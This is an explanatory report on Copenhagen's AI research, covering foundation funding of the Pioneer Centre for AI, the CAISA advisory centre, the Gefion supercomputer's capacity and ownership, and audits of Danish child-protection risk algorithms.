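# Copenhagen as a centre of AI research, computing and AI safety activism

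## How foundations and universities built Copenhagen's AI research

Copenhagen, the capital of Denmark, is the country's main centre for artificial intelligence (AI) research. The city and its suburbs have Denmark's largest AI research centre, its first AI supercomputer, companies that sell AI to health and care services, and a small community of people who worry about extreme risks from the technology. Three universities in the area do AI research on a large scale. The University of Copenhagen (UCPH) is Denmark's oldest and largest university. The Technical University of Denmark (DTU) has its main campus in Lyngby, a suburb to the north. The IT University of Copenhagen (ITU) is much smaller and teaches only information technology and its uses.

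Two easily confused bodies of research deal with harm from AI. Trustworthy AI means making systems fair, explainable and accountable in their current uses. A typical question is whether a model that ranks patients for treatment makes more mistakes about women than about men, and whether a doctor can find out why it ranked a given patient last. Work on existential risk concerns the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers in this field typically ask whether people could still correct or switch off a system more capable than they are. Some methods, such as techniques for looking inside a model, serve both purposes. But researchers disagree over which problem deserves the attention, and UCPH has some outspoken critics of the AI safety movement.

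### Private foundations in Danish science

Much of the money for Danish science comes from charitable foundations that own companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer, and the Lundbeck Foundation controls the drug maker Lundbeck. The Villum Foundation's wealth comes from Velux roof windows. Each receives dividends from its company and gives part of them away, so when a few Danish exporters do well, Danish laboratories later receive more money.

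Danish universities' research income from private Danish sources rose from DKK 2.2 billion in 2014 to DKK 5.6 billion in 2024, an increase of 159 per cent after inflation, according to *Tal om forskning & innovation* (2026), a set of statistics from the universities' joint association, Universities Denmark. Most of that money comes from foundations. Universities count a grant as income only as the project runs, so more income will follow from grants already awarded. University researchers won DKK 15 billion in outside grants in 2024, including DKK 8 billion from private Danish sources, DKK 4.3 billion from Danish public bodies and DKK 2.1 billion from the EU.

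Core state funding, which universities may spend on any research they like, was about the same in 2024 as in 2014 after adjusting for inflation. Its share of research income fell because other funding grew. Political agreements added DKK 500 million for 2025 and DKK 800 million for 2026, which Universities Denmark expects to bring the share back to about half.

The balance affects which subjects grow. In 2024, foundations and similar organisations paid for DKK 2 billion of research in the natural sciences and DKK 263 million in the humanities. A large grant can also leave the university with extra costs, since money for PhD students does not automatically cover buildings and administration. Six foundations and the universities have agreed on a fixed way to divide these costs. When the Novo Nordisk Foundation announced the deal, Brian Bech Nielsen, then chair of Universities Denmark, expected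 it to free money that universities could allocate themselves.

### The Pioneer Centre for AI

Copenhagen's largest AI research centre came out of this system. In national budget negotiations, the parties in parliament agreed to put DKK 177 million into a few new centres for basic research on major societal problems. The Danish National Research Foundation (DNRF), which parliament created in 1991 with public capital, added DKK 223 million. The four private foundations supplied DKK 600 million, according to the DNRF's *Agreement on Pioneer Centers initiative is in place*. The state thus got a DKK 1 billion scheme for DKK 177 million of new money, and in return it shared the choice of subject. The five foundations chose artificial intelligence, along with climate and energy.

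The funders later raised the total to DKK 1.15 billion and divided it among four centres. The Danish National Research Foundation's *DNRF self assessment 2025* (2025) lists the contributions to the whole scheme. The Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Villum Foundation's *Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence* give the two foundations' shares of the AI centre's funding.

| Funder | Whole scheme, DKK million | AI centre, DKK million |
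|---|---|---|
| Ministry and DNRF | 410 (177 + 233) | 144 |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 200 | 54 |
| Villum Foundation | 175 | 47.5 |
| Lundbeck and Carlsberg foundations | 365 (200 + 165) | about 107 |
| Total | 1,150 | about 352 |

Two of the figures for the AI centre are inferences. The Danish National Research Foundation's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) lists a grant of DKK 144 million for it, without giving the source of the money. The report's entries for the four centres add up to DKK 410 million, the exact amount the ministry and the DNRF contributed together, so the DKK 144 million is very probably the public share. The Lundbeck and Carlsberg figure is the remainder. On this reading, private foundations pay about 59 per cent of the centre's grant, including about 15 per cent from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. That foundation is far more visible in the city's computing, through its stake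 in the Gefion supercomputer, than in the Pioneer Centre's budget.

The five funders and five universities approved the agreement in October 2021. The Danish National Research Foundation's *Agreement ready for Pioneer Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) puts the grant at DKK 352 million over 13 years, while the centre's website gives DKK 354 million. Spread evenly, that is about DKK 27 million (€3.6 million) a year. This is modest compared with what Danish universities received from private sources in 2024, which was roughly two hundred times that annual amount.

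UCPH hosts the centre, but DTU, ITU, Aarhus University and Aalborg University each receive part of the grant to hire PhD students and postdocs and to help recruit faculty. Aarhus and Aalborg are in Jutland, in the west of the country, so some of the money goes outside Copenhagen. An equal split would give each university a little over DKK 5 million a year, enough for a small research group.

The centre received secure funding in exchange for a modest budget. Danish research centres commonly face a midterm review that can end their funding, but the Danish National Research Foundation exempted the Pioneer centres from such reviews for at least 13 years so that they could take on high-risk projects. They can get five more years if the funders find the money.

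The grant was also awarded in an unusual way. The DNRF must normally distribute money in open competition, but for the Pioneer scheme a steering committee from the foundations chose the subjects, helped to look for leaders, worked with the host universities on the proposals and then evaluated them with peer reviews and interviews. This procedure makes sense for recruiting somebody who is not looking for a job in Denmark, but it meant that the committee judged proposals it had helped to prepare.

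For AI, the search led to Serge Belongie, an American specialist in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. He held a named chair and was an associate dean at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's technology campus in New York. According to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *The Centre*, Belongie was recruited to develop the proposal and then lead the resulting centre, and he moved a whole laboratory to UCPH's computer science department. The centre first worked from temporary rooms in the Østerbro district and officially opened on 28 March 2022. In February 2023 it moved into the university's old astronomical observatory, which is in the Botanical Garden and has 60 workspaces.

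The Pioneer Centre for AI's building in central Copenhagen matters because the centre has staff at five universities. By the end of 2023, more than 100 guests a week were using the 30 desks set aside for visiting affiliates, according to *2023 Højdepunkter*, the centre's summary of the year's highlights. The centre also began using its own computing cluster that year, and 14 PhD students started, with all five universities represented.

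### Seven themes and ten problems

The centre divides its research into seven "collaboratories", each covering one basic theme in AI. Two or three senior researchers, usually from different universities, lead each one.

| Collaboratory | What it studies | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Causality and Explainability | What causes a pattern in data, and why a model gives the answer it gives | Sebastian Weichwald (UCPH), Aasa Feragen (DTU), Ira Assent (Aarhus) |
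| Extended Reality | Virtual and augmented reality, and how people use them | Kasper Hornbæk (UCPH), Dan Witzner Hansen (ITU), Hans Gellersen (Aarhus) |
| Fine-Grained Analysis | Telling very similar things apart, such as related species | Mads Nielsen (UCPH), Thomas Moeslund (Aalborg) |
| Learning Theory and Optimisation | How well models can learn, and how to train them | Christian Igel and Ole Winther (UCPH) |
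| Signals and Decoding | Extracting information from measured signals, such as sound | Lars Kai Hansen (DTU), Zheng-Hua Tan (Aalborg) |
| Speech and Language | Systems that process speech and text | Isabelle Augenstein (UCPH), Christian Hardmeier (ITU) |
| Networks and Graphs | Data about connections, for instance between people | Sune Lehmann (DTU), Roberta Sinatra (UCPH and ITU) |

Twelve of these sixteen leaders work at the three universities in Greater Copenhagen, so the scientific direction is more concentrated in the capital than the list of partners suggests.

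The University of Copenhagen's *Pioneer Centre for AI* page lists ten societal challenges that cut across the seven themes. They include health, climate and conservation, education, crisis response, the verification of information, and "security, ethics, and justice". Each project should advance one of the themes and help address one of the challenges. To help connect the two, experts from outside the universities mentor PhD students and suggest partnerships, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *National Advisory Board* page.

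Two projects from 2023 show the grid in use. Igel, from the learning theory group, worked with colleagues on a method that uses satellite images and laser measurements from aircraft to count individual trees, outline their crowns and estimate their height across a whole country. These measurements give an estimate of how much wood, and therefore carbon, Denmark's landscapes hold. The postdoc Joakim Bruslund Haurum presented BIOSCAN-1M, a collection of more than a million insect images, each with a classification and DNA data. Models can be trained on it to tell insects apart, a first step towards measuring biodiversity by machine.

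The best-known work by researchers linked to the centre is life2vec, a model that Lehmann and colleagues trained on Danish public registers and described in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*. The registers cover residents' health, education, occupation, income, address and working hours, and researchers can link the records. The model treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a move, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. It gives each kind of event a position in a mathematical space, where events that play similar parts in people's lives lie close together. From a person's sequence, it predicts outcomes ranging from early death to personality traits. The Pioneer Centre for AI reports that life2vec predicted these outcomes better than other models.

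A ranking of that kind doesn't show how often the prediction is wrong, which is what matters most to an individual. A link between, say, an address and an early death also doesn't show that moving house would help anyone. The model learned from the records of one small country, which are exceptionally complete, so there is little reason to expect the same accuracy elsewhere. The research result is about how much of a life follows patterns that registers can capture. If the model were used as a tool, it would produce a risk score, and Danish public services have already had trouble with risk scores, as an ITU audit of a child-protection algorithm found.

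Explainability is the part of trustworthy AI that has its own collaboratory, but the language group also works on it. Augenstein, who became a co-leader in March 2023, works on automated fact-checking. Such a system picks out a claim, searches for evidence and predicts whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim. A verdict alone is of little use to a journalist, who needs to see which evidence decided it and whether the explanation matches what the model did. Hornbæk, who approaches trust from the user's side, received almost DKK 30 million from the Villum Foundation for a theory of when computer systems are usable, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *News & Events* page. That grant is larger than the centre's average yearly budget, which suggests that the centre matters partly because it brings together money from other foundation grants.

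Existential risks such as extinction or loss of control are not named among the grid's seven themes and ten challenges, though "security, ethics, and justice" is broad enough to include work on them. The agenda is about AI in society today. On the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Pioneer Centre for AI* page, Belongie describes the centre's subject as "high-touch, messy, deeply human problems", to which social science, journalism and public policy contribute alongside technology.

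The Pioneer Centre for AI reports 1,408 researchers and 624 publications on its website. Most of these researchers must be affiliates with other employers, because the centre's grant of DKK 27 million a year would come to less than DKK 20,000 for each of them. The publication count is some measure of the centre's activity but not of what it added, because most of its leaders already held professorships and would have published anyway.

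No independent evaluation of the centre is public. Its rules provide for reviews in years four and eight, in which the funders take part. The reviews include a visit from a scientific advisory board, a self-assessment and a new staffing plan. The Danish National Research Foundation (DNRF) wrote in its 2025 self-assessment that it was too early to judge the scheme's outcomes, and admitted that attracting world leaders in competitive fields had been hard. In *Strategiske prioriteter for Danmarks Grundforskningsfond, 2026-2030* (2026), it promised a systematic evaluation of the whole programme. It will carry this out with the private foundations that paid for the centres, so the evaluation's independence will depend on who does the assessing.

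### CAISA and advice to the state

In 2025 the government added a second centre, the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society (CAISA). Its role is to advise public authorities and companies on using AI, do independent research and monitor generative AI, according to the OECD's entry *Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2025). UCPH leads it with Aalborg University, and researchers from Aarhus, DTU and ITU take part. Its head, Rebecca Adler-Nissen, is a political scientist.

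The two centres share researchers. The University of Copenhagen's *New national centre to strengthen responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Belongie, Lehmann and Moeslund among CAISA's ten chief researchers, and Moeslund is also its deputy director. Lehmann, the scientist behind life2vec, therefore now helps to lead the body that advises the state on AI. The overlap gives the state advisers who know the technology at first hand, but it also means that Denmark draws both its AI builders and its official AI advisers from one fairly small circle.

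CAISA, by contrast, has public funding of DKK 50.7 million over three years from parliament's research reserve and the digital affairs ministry, according to *New AI centre launches at University of Copenhagen*, an article in UCPH's independent newspaper, the University Post. That is about DKK 17 million a year, a little under two-thirds of the Pioneer Centre's average. It is also less secure, because the grant runs out in 2028.

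When CAISA opened on 9 May 2025, it had four pilot projects under way. One, part of an international study, looks at how people use generative AI in everyday life and how Danes feel about AI in public institutions. Adler-Nissen also promised regular short briefs for citizens and officials, saying that many of the people who make decisions about AI have no time for academic articles. CAISA is also interested in a public chatbot that would answer equally well whatever a citizen's age, gender, home region or difficulty with reading.

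### ELLIS and EurIPS

Belongie's recruitment also gave Copenhagen a larger part in European AI research. In 2022 he joined the board of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine learning researchers across the continent. He became its president in 2025, when members confirmed a new board for a two-year term. He succeeded Bernhard Schölkopf, one of the network's founders (ELLIS, 2025).

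The most visible result was EurIPS, a conference where authors could present papers that NeurIPS had accepted. NeurIPS is one of the most important meetings in machine learning, but it traditionally takes place in North America, so researchers often have to cross the Atlantic to present there. Belongie and two DTU professors, Feragen and Søren Hauberg, organised EurIPS as a European counterpart. NeurIPS (2025) endorsed the plan in July and helped to collect the fees. Registration sold out, and about 2,200 people came to the Bella Center, south of central Copenhagen, in the first week of December 2025.

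Hauberg had hoped for four workshops. The organisers received 50 proposals and ended up with 18 workshops and almost 600 posters, on a month's notice, according to DTU Compute's *EurIPS 2025 an experiment with major impact but what comes next* (2025). In a live poll on why people had come, 20 per cent chose European collaboration, 15 per cent each chose the climate and European sovereignty, and 14 per cent preferred a smaller event. The audience had already chosen Copenhagen over San Diego, so the poll is weak evidence about European researchers in general.

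At the event, SPRIND, a German federal agency for breakthrough innovation, launched a €125 million competition for new European AI laboratories (ELLIS, 2026). That is more than two and a half times the Pioneer Centre's entire 13-year grant of €47 million.

The conference did not stay in Copenhagen. Within a week of its close, ELLIS's *EurIPS 2026* (2025) invited other cities to host the next one, and asked for a single budget and a venue with room for many more workshops. NeurIPS also adopted the idea of parallel meetings, announcing official satellites in Paris and Atlanta for its 2026 conference in Sydney, and scheduled its main 2027 meeting in Europe (NeurIPS, 2026).

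## The Gefion supercomputer: ownership, capacity and access

The Novo Nordisk Foundation paid for most of the Gefion supercomputer. It committed about DKK 600 million to the initial costs, and the Export and Investment Fund of Denmark (EIFO), a state-owned investor, contributed DKK 100 million, according to the foundation's *Denmark’s first AI supercomputer is now operational*. Together they founded a company, the Danish Centre for AI Innovation (DCAI), which owns Gefion, runs it and charges people to use it.

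A nationwide consultation had identified a lack of computing power as a main obstacle for Danish AI researchers. The foundation said the country had no supercomputer built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train nearly all modern AI models. A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits AI because training a model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers.

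The partners announced the project in March 2024. Gefion is named after the Norse goddess of ploughing (The Next Web, *Denmark is building an Nvidia AI supercomputer*, 2024). The American chipmaker Nvidia supplied the design and the GPUs, and Eviden, part of the French group Atos, assembled the machine. King Frederik X and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, switched it on at a ceremony in Copenhagen in October 2024.

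Gefion is in a data centre owned by the American company Digital Realty. Datatechvibe's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Inaugurates DCAI's Danish Supercomputer* places the building in Copenhagen, but doi.dk's *Companies and researchers now have access to Danish AI supercomputer* (2026) reports that the exact address is secret. DCAI's office is in Lyngby.

### What the machine can do

Gefion started with 191 Nvidia DGX units, each with eight H100 GPUs and two Intel CPUs, for a total of 1,528 GPUs. A fast Nvidia network connects the units so that they can work on one task. This is necessary for large models, which do not fit on a single GPU and must be split across several that constantly exchange results.

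DCAI's *An AI supercomputer for Innovation at scale* now lists "more than 1,540" GPUs, up from the original 1,528. It describes a mix of H100s and newer B300s without giving the number of each. Nvidia's B300 units also hold eight chips each, so DCAI may have added two units, bringing the total to 1,544. If so, the newer chips have increased the GPU count by about one per cent and the speed by somewhat more.

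A rule in EU law gives a useful measure of what this amounts to. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of that speed is a reasonable assumption:

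1,528 chips × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.1 × 10^17 operations a second

10^25 ÷ (6.1 × 10^17) ≈ 16.4 million seconds ≈ 190 days

Training one such model would therefore take all of Gefion's capacity for more than six months. The Next Web gives a speed about ten times higher, six exaflops (6 × 10^18 operations a second), but that is the peak speed in FP8, a less precise number format. Training partly in FP8 would shorten the run, but by much less than a factor of ten.

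Gefion can easily handle smaller jobs. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, which Gefion could do in six days. Adapting an existing model to Danish, or training a specialised one on proteins or weather, usually takes far less computation.

Gefion is large for Danish science but small for building general-purpose models that compete with the leading ones. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee, about 65 times as many as Gefion has. On the same assumptions, it would finish the 190-day run in three days. The biggest clusters have since grown to hundreds of thousands of chips, and 500,000 chips as fast as the H100 would finish that run in about 14 hours. DCAI has advertised Gefion's 21st place on the Top500 list of supercomputers, but owners enter that list voluntarily and many company clusters are missing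 from it.

### Who gets to use it

DCAI opened with a competition for pilot projects. It received over 50 proposals in three weeks and chose six.

| Organisation | Pilot project |
|---|---|
| University of Copenhagen | Simulating quantum algorithms that calculate how molecules recognise each other |
| Technical University of Denmark | Modelling how an enzyme converts CO2 |
| University of Copenhagen, with DTU | A general model of genomes, for studying mutations and designing vaccines |
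| Go Autonomous, a startup | Reading business documents from their text, layout and images |
| Teton, a health startup, with the University of Copenhagen | A care assistant trained on video |
| Danish Meteorological Institute | Faster weather forecasts |

Since then Gefion has been open to anyone who can pay. DCAI charges by GPU use, and before setting final prices it advised researchers to budget at market rates. At an illustrative price of DKK 20 per GPU-hour, a research group renting one eight-GPU unit for 30 days would pay about DKK 115,000. The 190-day run would take nearly seven million GPU-hours and cost about DKK 140 million, five times the Pioneer Centre's average yearly budget.

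Even the smaller sum is a problem for a research group that hasn't budgeted for it. *Gefion HPC (Partner)*, an undated notice to members of the Pioneer Centre for AI (P1), is labelled "Not Free, Waiting List". The centre might help pay for a test run, but it expected researchers to bring their own funding and was still working out how to get them started.

DCAI's *37 New Research Projects to Use Denmark’s AI Supercomputer Gefion* describes easier access, in which researchers need no application or approval. This is compatible with the other account, because the waiting list belonged to the Pioneer Centre's own scheme. DCAI also acknowledges that many researchers are not used to budgeting for computing in their projects.

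The Novo Nordisk Foundation fills part of that gap with vouchers for GPU hours. The 37 projects in DCAI's announcement come from six universities, four hospitals and institutions such as the Danish Cancer Society and Statens Serum Institut, the national institute for infectious diseases. Their subjects range from medical images and vaccines to ecology and materials. Researchers who cannot afford to buy computing time need the foundation's approval, and the programme favours mature projects that already have data and staff and lack only computing power.

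The foundation's vouchers pay for computing time at DCAI, which it majority-owns, so a grant to a scientist is also revenue for the foundation's own company. Researchers still get computing they could not otherwise afford, but voucher sales are weak evidence that Gefion could support itself commercially. The announcement gives the number of projects but not their computing hours, so it does not show how much of Gefion's capacity the projects use.

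Companies use Gefion too. In December 2025 Netcompany (2025), Denmark's largest IT company, announced that it had put its EASLEY AI platform on the machine so that businesses and public authorities could build AI assistants. In May 2026 DCAI connected Gefion to ServiceFabric, a Digital Realty network that links data centres and cloud services in more than 600 places. The connection makes it easier for customers who keep their data abroad or in a public cloud to reach the GPUs.

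### Two early results

The University of Copenhagen's quantum pilot aimed to raise the size of a simulated quantum computer from 36 to 40 qubits, and DCAI has since reported successful simulations at 40. A qubit is the basic unit of memory in a quantum computer. Each additional qubit doubles the work of the simulation, so adding four multiplies it by 16.

The most direct way to simulate a quantum computer on an ordinary one is to store one number for every possible combination of the qubits' values, and *n* qubits have 2^*n* combinations. That is about 69 billion numbers for 36 qubits and 1.1 trillion for 40. At 16 bytes per number, the larger simulation needs about 18 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing the numbers alone would take about 220 chips, compared with 14 for 36 qubits. The chips also have to exchange data throughout the calculation, so the simulation is a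 good test of Gefion's network.

The result shows that Gefion can run one very large calculation across many chips, and such simulations let scientists check quantum algorithms before a reliable quantum computer exists. It did not produce a discovery about molecules, which was the pilot's longer-term purpose. The successful simulation is best read as proof that an ordinary computer can still keep up with a quantum computer at 40 qubits, although Nvidia's *Denmark Launches Leading Sovereign AI Supercomputer to Solve Scientific Challenges* described that number as close to "quantum supremacy", the point where a quantum computer outperforms an ordinary one. Simulating 43 qubits by the same method would need more memory than all of Gefion's original GPUs have.

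In the weather pilot, the Danish Meteorological Institute used Gefion to develop an AI model that produces a forecast in minutes, doi.dk reported in May 2026. Nvidia had said that conventional methods take hours. The institute had also hoped for more accurate forecasts, but the gain in speed does not show that it achieved them.

### The November 2026 investment

Netcompany became DCAI's third owner on 10 November 2026, when it bought new shares for DKK 325 million (Elkjær, 2026, *Netcompany skyder 325 mio. kr. i dansk supercomputer*, in the business daily Børsen). According to EIFO, the whole investment is DKK 500 million. *Netcompany Agrees to Invest DKK 325 Million in Gefion Operator* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that EIFO is contributing DKK 150 million and the foundation an undisclosed amount. Subtracting the two known contributions from the total leaves about DKK 25 million for the foundation.

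| Owner | Share before (inferred) | New money, DKK million | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | about 80% | about 25 (inferred) | 52.6% |
| EIFO | about 20% | 150 | 23.7% |
| Netcompany | none | 325 | 23.7% |

The earlier shares are inferred because the published figures conflict. At the launch, the Novo Nordisk Foundation said EIFO owned 15 per cent. The new share price values DCAI at DKK 875 million before the investment and about DKK 1,375 million after it, which makes EIFO's 23.7 per cent worth roughly DKK 325 million. Subtracting the DKK 150 million EIFO has just invested leaves about DKK 175 million for its old shares, or 20 per cent of DKK 875 million. If EIFO had still owned 15 per cent before the investment, it would own only about 20 per cent after it.

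EIFO probably bought more shares in between. Its report on the first half of 2025 lists an investment in DCAI, made together with the foundation, among the period's highlights. The DKK 875 million valuation is a quarter more than the DKK 700 million the two founders first put up, but if they added money in 2025, DCAI gained less value than that difference suggests.

Government ministers helped present the deal, and Euronews reported it under the headline *Dänemark investiert 500 Millionen DKK in KI-Supercomputer Gefion* (2026), or "Denmark invests DKK 500 million in AI supercomputer Gefion". Netcompany is providing nearly two-thirds of the DKK 500 million (€67 million), and the state is providing 30 per cent through EIFO.

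DCAI will spend the money on more computing capacity, supporting technology and its organisation. Nana Bule, who chairs the board, said that Gefion was close to full, and EIFO's chief executive, Peder Lundquist, expected Danish demand for AI computing to grow at least sixfold within five years. Both speak for organisations with an interest in the expansion, and neither claim comes with published usage data. The partners also expect demand to move from training models to running them for large numbers of users. Gefion's modest size matters less for this work because many small jobs can share the chips.

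The new DKK 500 million will increase Gefion's capacity less than sixfold. The first DKK 700 million paid for 1,528 chips and their supporting infrastructure. At the same cost per chip, the new money would buy about 1,100 more, an increase of roughly 70 per cent. Newer chips provide more computing power for the money, but some of the funding will go to software and staff.

Netcompany, a part-owner of DCAI, can now nominate one of DCAI's four directors, and its chief executive, André Rogaczewski, was due to take the seat. It also sells AI services that run on Gefion and plans to supply the software that manages access to the machine. A rival IT company that wants to use Gefion to serve public authorities would have to rent capacity from a business its competitor partly owns. The foundation's majority gives some protection against favouritism, but published rules on prices and queue priority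 would give more, especially while capacity is short.

### Danish control and American technology

DCAI and the government both call Gefion "sovereign". Nvidia, which promotes the term, defines sovereign AI as a country's capacity to produce AI with its own data, workforce, infrastructure and business networks. The definition leaves out the ability to make the chips, which suits Nvidia because it sells them to governments.

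Gefion's three owners are all Danish, and they decide who may buy time on it, what it costs and when to expand. A hospital can analyse patient records there without sending them out of the country or handing them to an American cloud company. DCAI states that Gefion complies with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, with its cybersecurity directive, NIS2, and with the international information security standard ISO 27001. DCAI has also announced that it passed a privacy audit and the first stage of ISO certification, which mainly checks documents and readiness. These rules concern how well an operator protects data, so an operator can meet all of them and still depend entirely on foreign suppliers.

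Gefion depends on American suppliers. Its GPUs, network and much of its preinstalled software come from Nvidia, and its CPUs come from Intel. The US government controls exports of advanced chips, so it could delay spare parts or block the next expansion, though it could not easily disable the chips already in Denmark. Danes have had reason to consider this risk since President Trump began pressing Denmark to give up Greenland. Switching to another supplier would be slow, because users would have to adapt programs written for Nvidia's software.

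Digital Realty, the American data-centre operator, controls the site, so a dispute or a sanction could interrupt Gefion's work. Access to data is a smaller concern. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows US authorities to order companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. This is a serious concern with an American cloud service, but a company that provides a building, electricity and cooling normally cannot read its tenants' data, so Digital Realty has little to hand over. For customers who connect from a foreign cloud through ServiceFabric, Gefion may process the data in Denmark, but the original copy remains where it was.

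DCAI and its landlord, Digital Realty, respond mainly by pointing to where the data is kept. Pernille Hoffmann, Digital Realty's Nordic head, told doi.dk that customers who do not want their data to leave Denmark can use Gefion. DCAI's Ali Syed said that the new connection makes it easier to move out of a public cloud. The business minister, Martin Lidegaard, made a broader claim in B.T.'s *Investering i supercomputer skal udbrede sikker AI* (2026), calling Gefion an investment in Europe's digital sovereignty and in its ability to compete when access to computing power is decisive.

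The minister's argument is reasonable if the alternative is renting. Without Gefion, many Danish users would rent the same Nvidia chips from an American cloud company and depend on both firms. Gefion removes the dependence on the cloud company. Denmark could reduce another dependence by moving the machine to a Danish-owned data centre, and Thylander, a Copenhagen property company, is building up a group of such centres with Danish investors (Thylander, 2026). The chips are much harder to replace because no European manufacturer offers an equivalent that DCAI could install in their place, and expanding Gefion with more Nvidia hardware will deepen the dependence on Nvidia.

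## Predictive algorithms in public services and the companies that supply them

The predictive tools tried by public services in and around Copenhagen required personal records, a legal right to combine them and staff willing to act on the results, but not a supercomputer like Gefion. Danish authorities have made several attempts to predict harm to children, but none of the resulting tools has gone into regular use.

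Municipalities run child protection in Denmark. Teachers, nurses, police officers and other public employees must send the municipality a notification when they are worried about a child. A caseworker then has 24 hours to judge whether the child is in immediate danger. Notifications rose from about 97,000 in 2015 to 138,000 in 2019, according to a 2023 project description from TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter, a research centre at Aarhus University (*Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i Fokus*). Copenhagen and Aarhus have worked on software to help caseworkers judge how urgent a notification is.

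### The Gladsaxe model

Gladsaxe is a suburb of about 70,000 people north-west of Copenhagen. In 2016 its staff noticed that they often didn't identify children in difficulty until the children were 8 to 12 years old, although separate departments had seen warning signs earlier. The employment service, for instance, was often the first to know that a long-term unemployed woman was pregnant, but it had no routine for telling the family department. The municipality wanted a model that would combine its departments' records and find children at risk before anyone sent a notification about them.

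*Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* ("Why the Gladsaxe model failed"; Kristensen, 2022) gives the fullest account of the project. Staff drew up 44 possible risk indicators for children aged 0 to 6, using the research literature, ten past cases and advice from caseworkers. According to Ratner and Schrøder's *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, the planned data included parents' employment history, substance abuse, missed appointments with the dentist or health nurse, and earlier notifications. The model was to learn from data on every child of that age in Gladsaxe, by comparing those the municipality considered vulnerable with the rest.

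Gladsaxe planned to use a decision tree because staff could follow the steps. The tree divides children into smaller and smaller groups, one question at a time. For example, it might separate children with an unemployed parent from the others, then divide each group by whether the family had missed a dental appointment. Each child's estimated risk is the share of vulnerable children in their final group.

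A caseworker would look at each child the model picked out and either delete the information or ask the family for consent to open a case. If the family refused, the municipality would delete the information. Managers argued that this protected privacy because staff would see only the selected families, and one of their slides showed the computer's analysis as a "statistical black hole". But the municipality would have combined several departments' records on every family with a small child without asking them.

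Gladsaxe needed an exemption from the consent rules to do this. It applied under a national scheme that lets selected municipalities depart from certain laws, and its council approved the application by 24 votes to 1 in September 2017. The interior ministry refused in December because it hoped to change the law for all municipalities instead. In March 2018 the government cited Gladsaxe's application in its plan against what it called ghettos. National newspapers and their readers then attacked the model as surveillance, and the data protection act that parliament passed in May did not give Gladsaxe the permission it needed.

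Staff kept developing the model until November. On 3 December 2018 thieves took four computers from the town hall, one of which held a spreadsheet with about 20,000 national identity numbers. The theft was not directly connected to the model, but eleven days later a party in the governing coalition withdrew its support, ending the majority in parliament. The municipality halted the project in January 2019.

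Gladsaxe never scored its families, although English-language reports have sometimes implied that it gave them a set number of points for unemployment or a missed appointment. The model was unfinished when the project stopped. The Danish media described it as a points system, but according to Kristensen it was not one.

Kristensen relied mainly on the municipality's documents and on 13 interviews with its politicians, managers and staff. He concluded that Gladsaxe had the skills and resources it needed but too little public support. The claim about skills and resources is doubtful. Staff had trouble with access to data, its quality and how far back it went, and there is no published measure of the model's accuracy. A town of 70,000 probably has only five or six thousand children under seven, few of them vulnerable, which is little data for a model with 44 indicators to choose from.

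### An audit of Decision Support

Far more information is public about Decision Support, a separate tool that Aarhus University and VIA University College developed with Silkeborg and Hjørring, two municipalities in Jutland. After a municipality received a notification about a child, the tool gave the child a risk score from 1 to 10. The pilot ran from November 2018 to February 2019 and covered 208 cases.

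Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) reported the audit in *Failing Our Youngest*. All three were from the IT University of Copenhagen, and two were also affiliated with the Pioneer Centre. They obtained the tool's formula and part of its documentation through a freedom of information request. They could not get the training data because of privacy rules, and the developers declined to share their code or evaluation results. The auditors could therefore test how the formula treats different children, but not how often its predictions came true.

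The developers had trained the model on about 120,000 notifications from 2014 and 2015. They counted a child as maltreated if, within 180 days, the authorities placed the child outside the home, received a severe notification or started a preventive measure. Preventive measures range from foster care to practical help for the family or a place in a youth club, and the documentation does not specify which ones counted. From almost 300 variables the method selected nine, which the formula adds up with different weights:

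raw score = 0.1175 + 0.0541 × (age − 9.63) ÷ 4.83 + eight similar terms

The other eight terms cover recent notifications, the type of notification, and earlier interventions and placements. Each year of age adds 0.0541 ÷ 4.83, or about 0.011, to the raw score. A notification about physical or sexual abuse adds about 0.148 for its type, the same as about 13 extra years of age. Cut-off values then convert the raw score to a scale from 1 to 10, with a tenth of the predictions at each level. A 10 therefore means that the risk is high compared with other cases, and is not a probability.

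Hansen and colleagues tested the algorithm on hypothetical children, changing one detail at a time. Any child over 13 scored at least 6 because of age alone. A 17-year-old with no notifications scored 8, while a newborn with a notification about the parents' substance abuse scored 6.

That teenager would never have met the tool, which scored only children with a notification. A fairer comparison leaves such children out, and its result depends on whether the new notification counts among the child's recent ones. The audit assumed that it does. The formula points the other way: the average number of notifications in the past 90 days is 0.49, and it would be at least 1 if every case included the new one. Applying the formula both ways gives these scores:

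| Invented child and reason for the notification | New notification counted | New notification not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn, parental substance abuse | 6 | 4 |
| One-year-old, physical or sexual abuse | 8 | 6 |
| 12-year-old, skipping school | 7 | 5 |
| 17-year-old, skipping school | 9 | 8 |

On the second reading, the 17-year-old truant scores twice as high as the newborn, so the age problem may be worse than the audit reported. In one pilot case that fits this reading, a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect got a score of 1, which the formula can produce only if it counts no notifications. The caseworker had given the child a 9 and kept that score.

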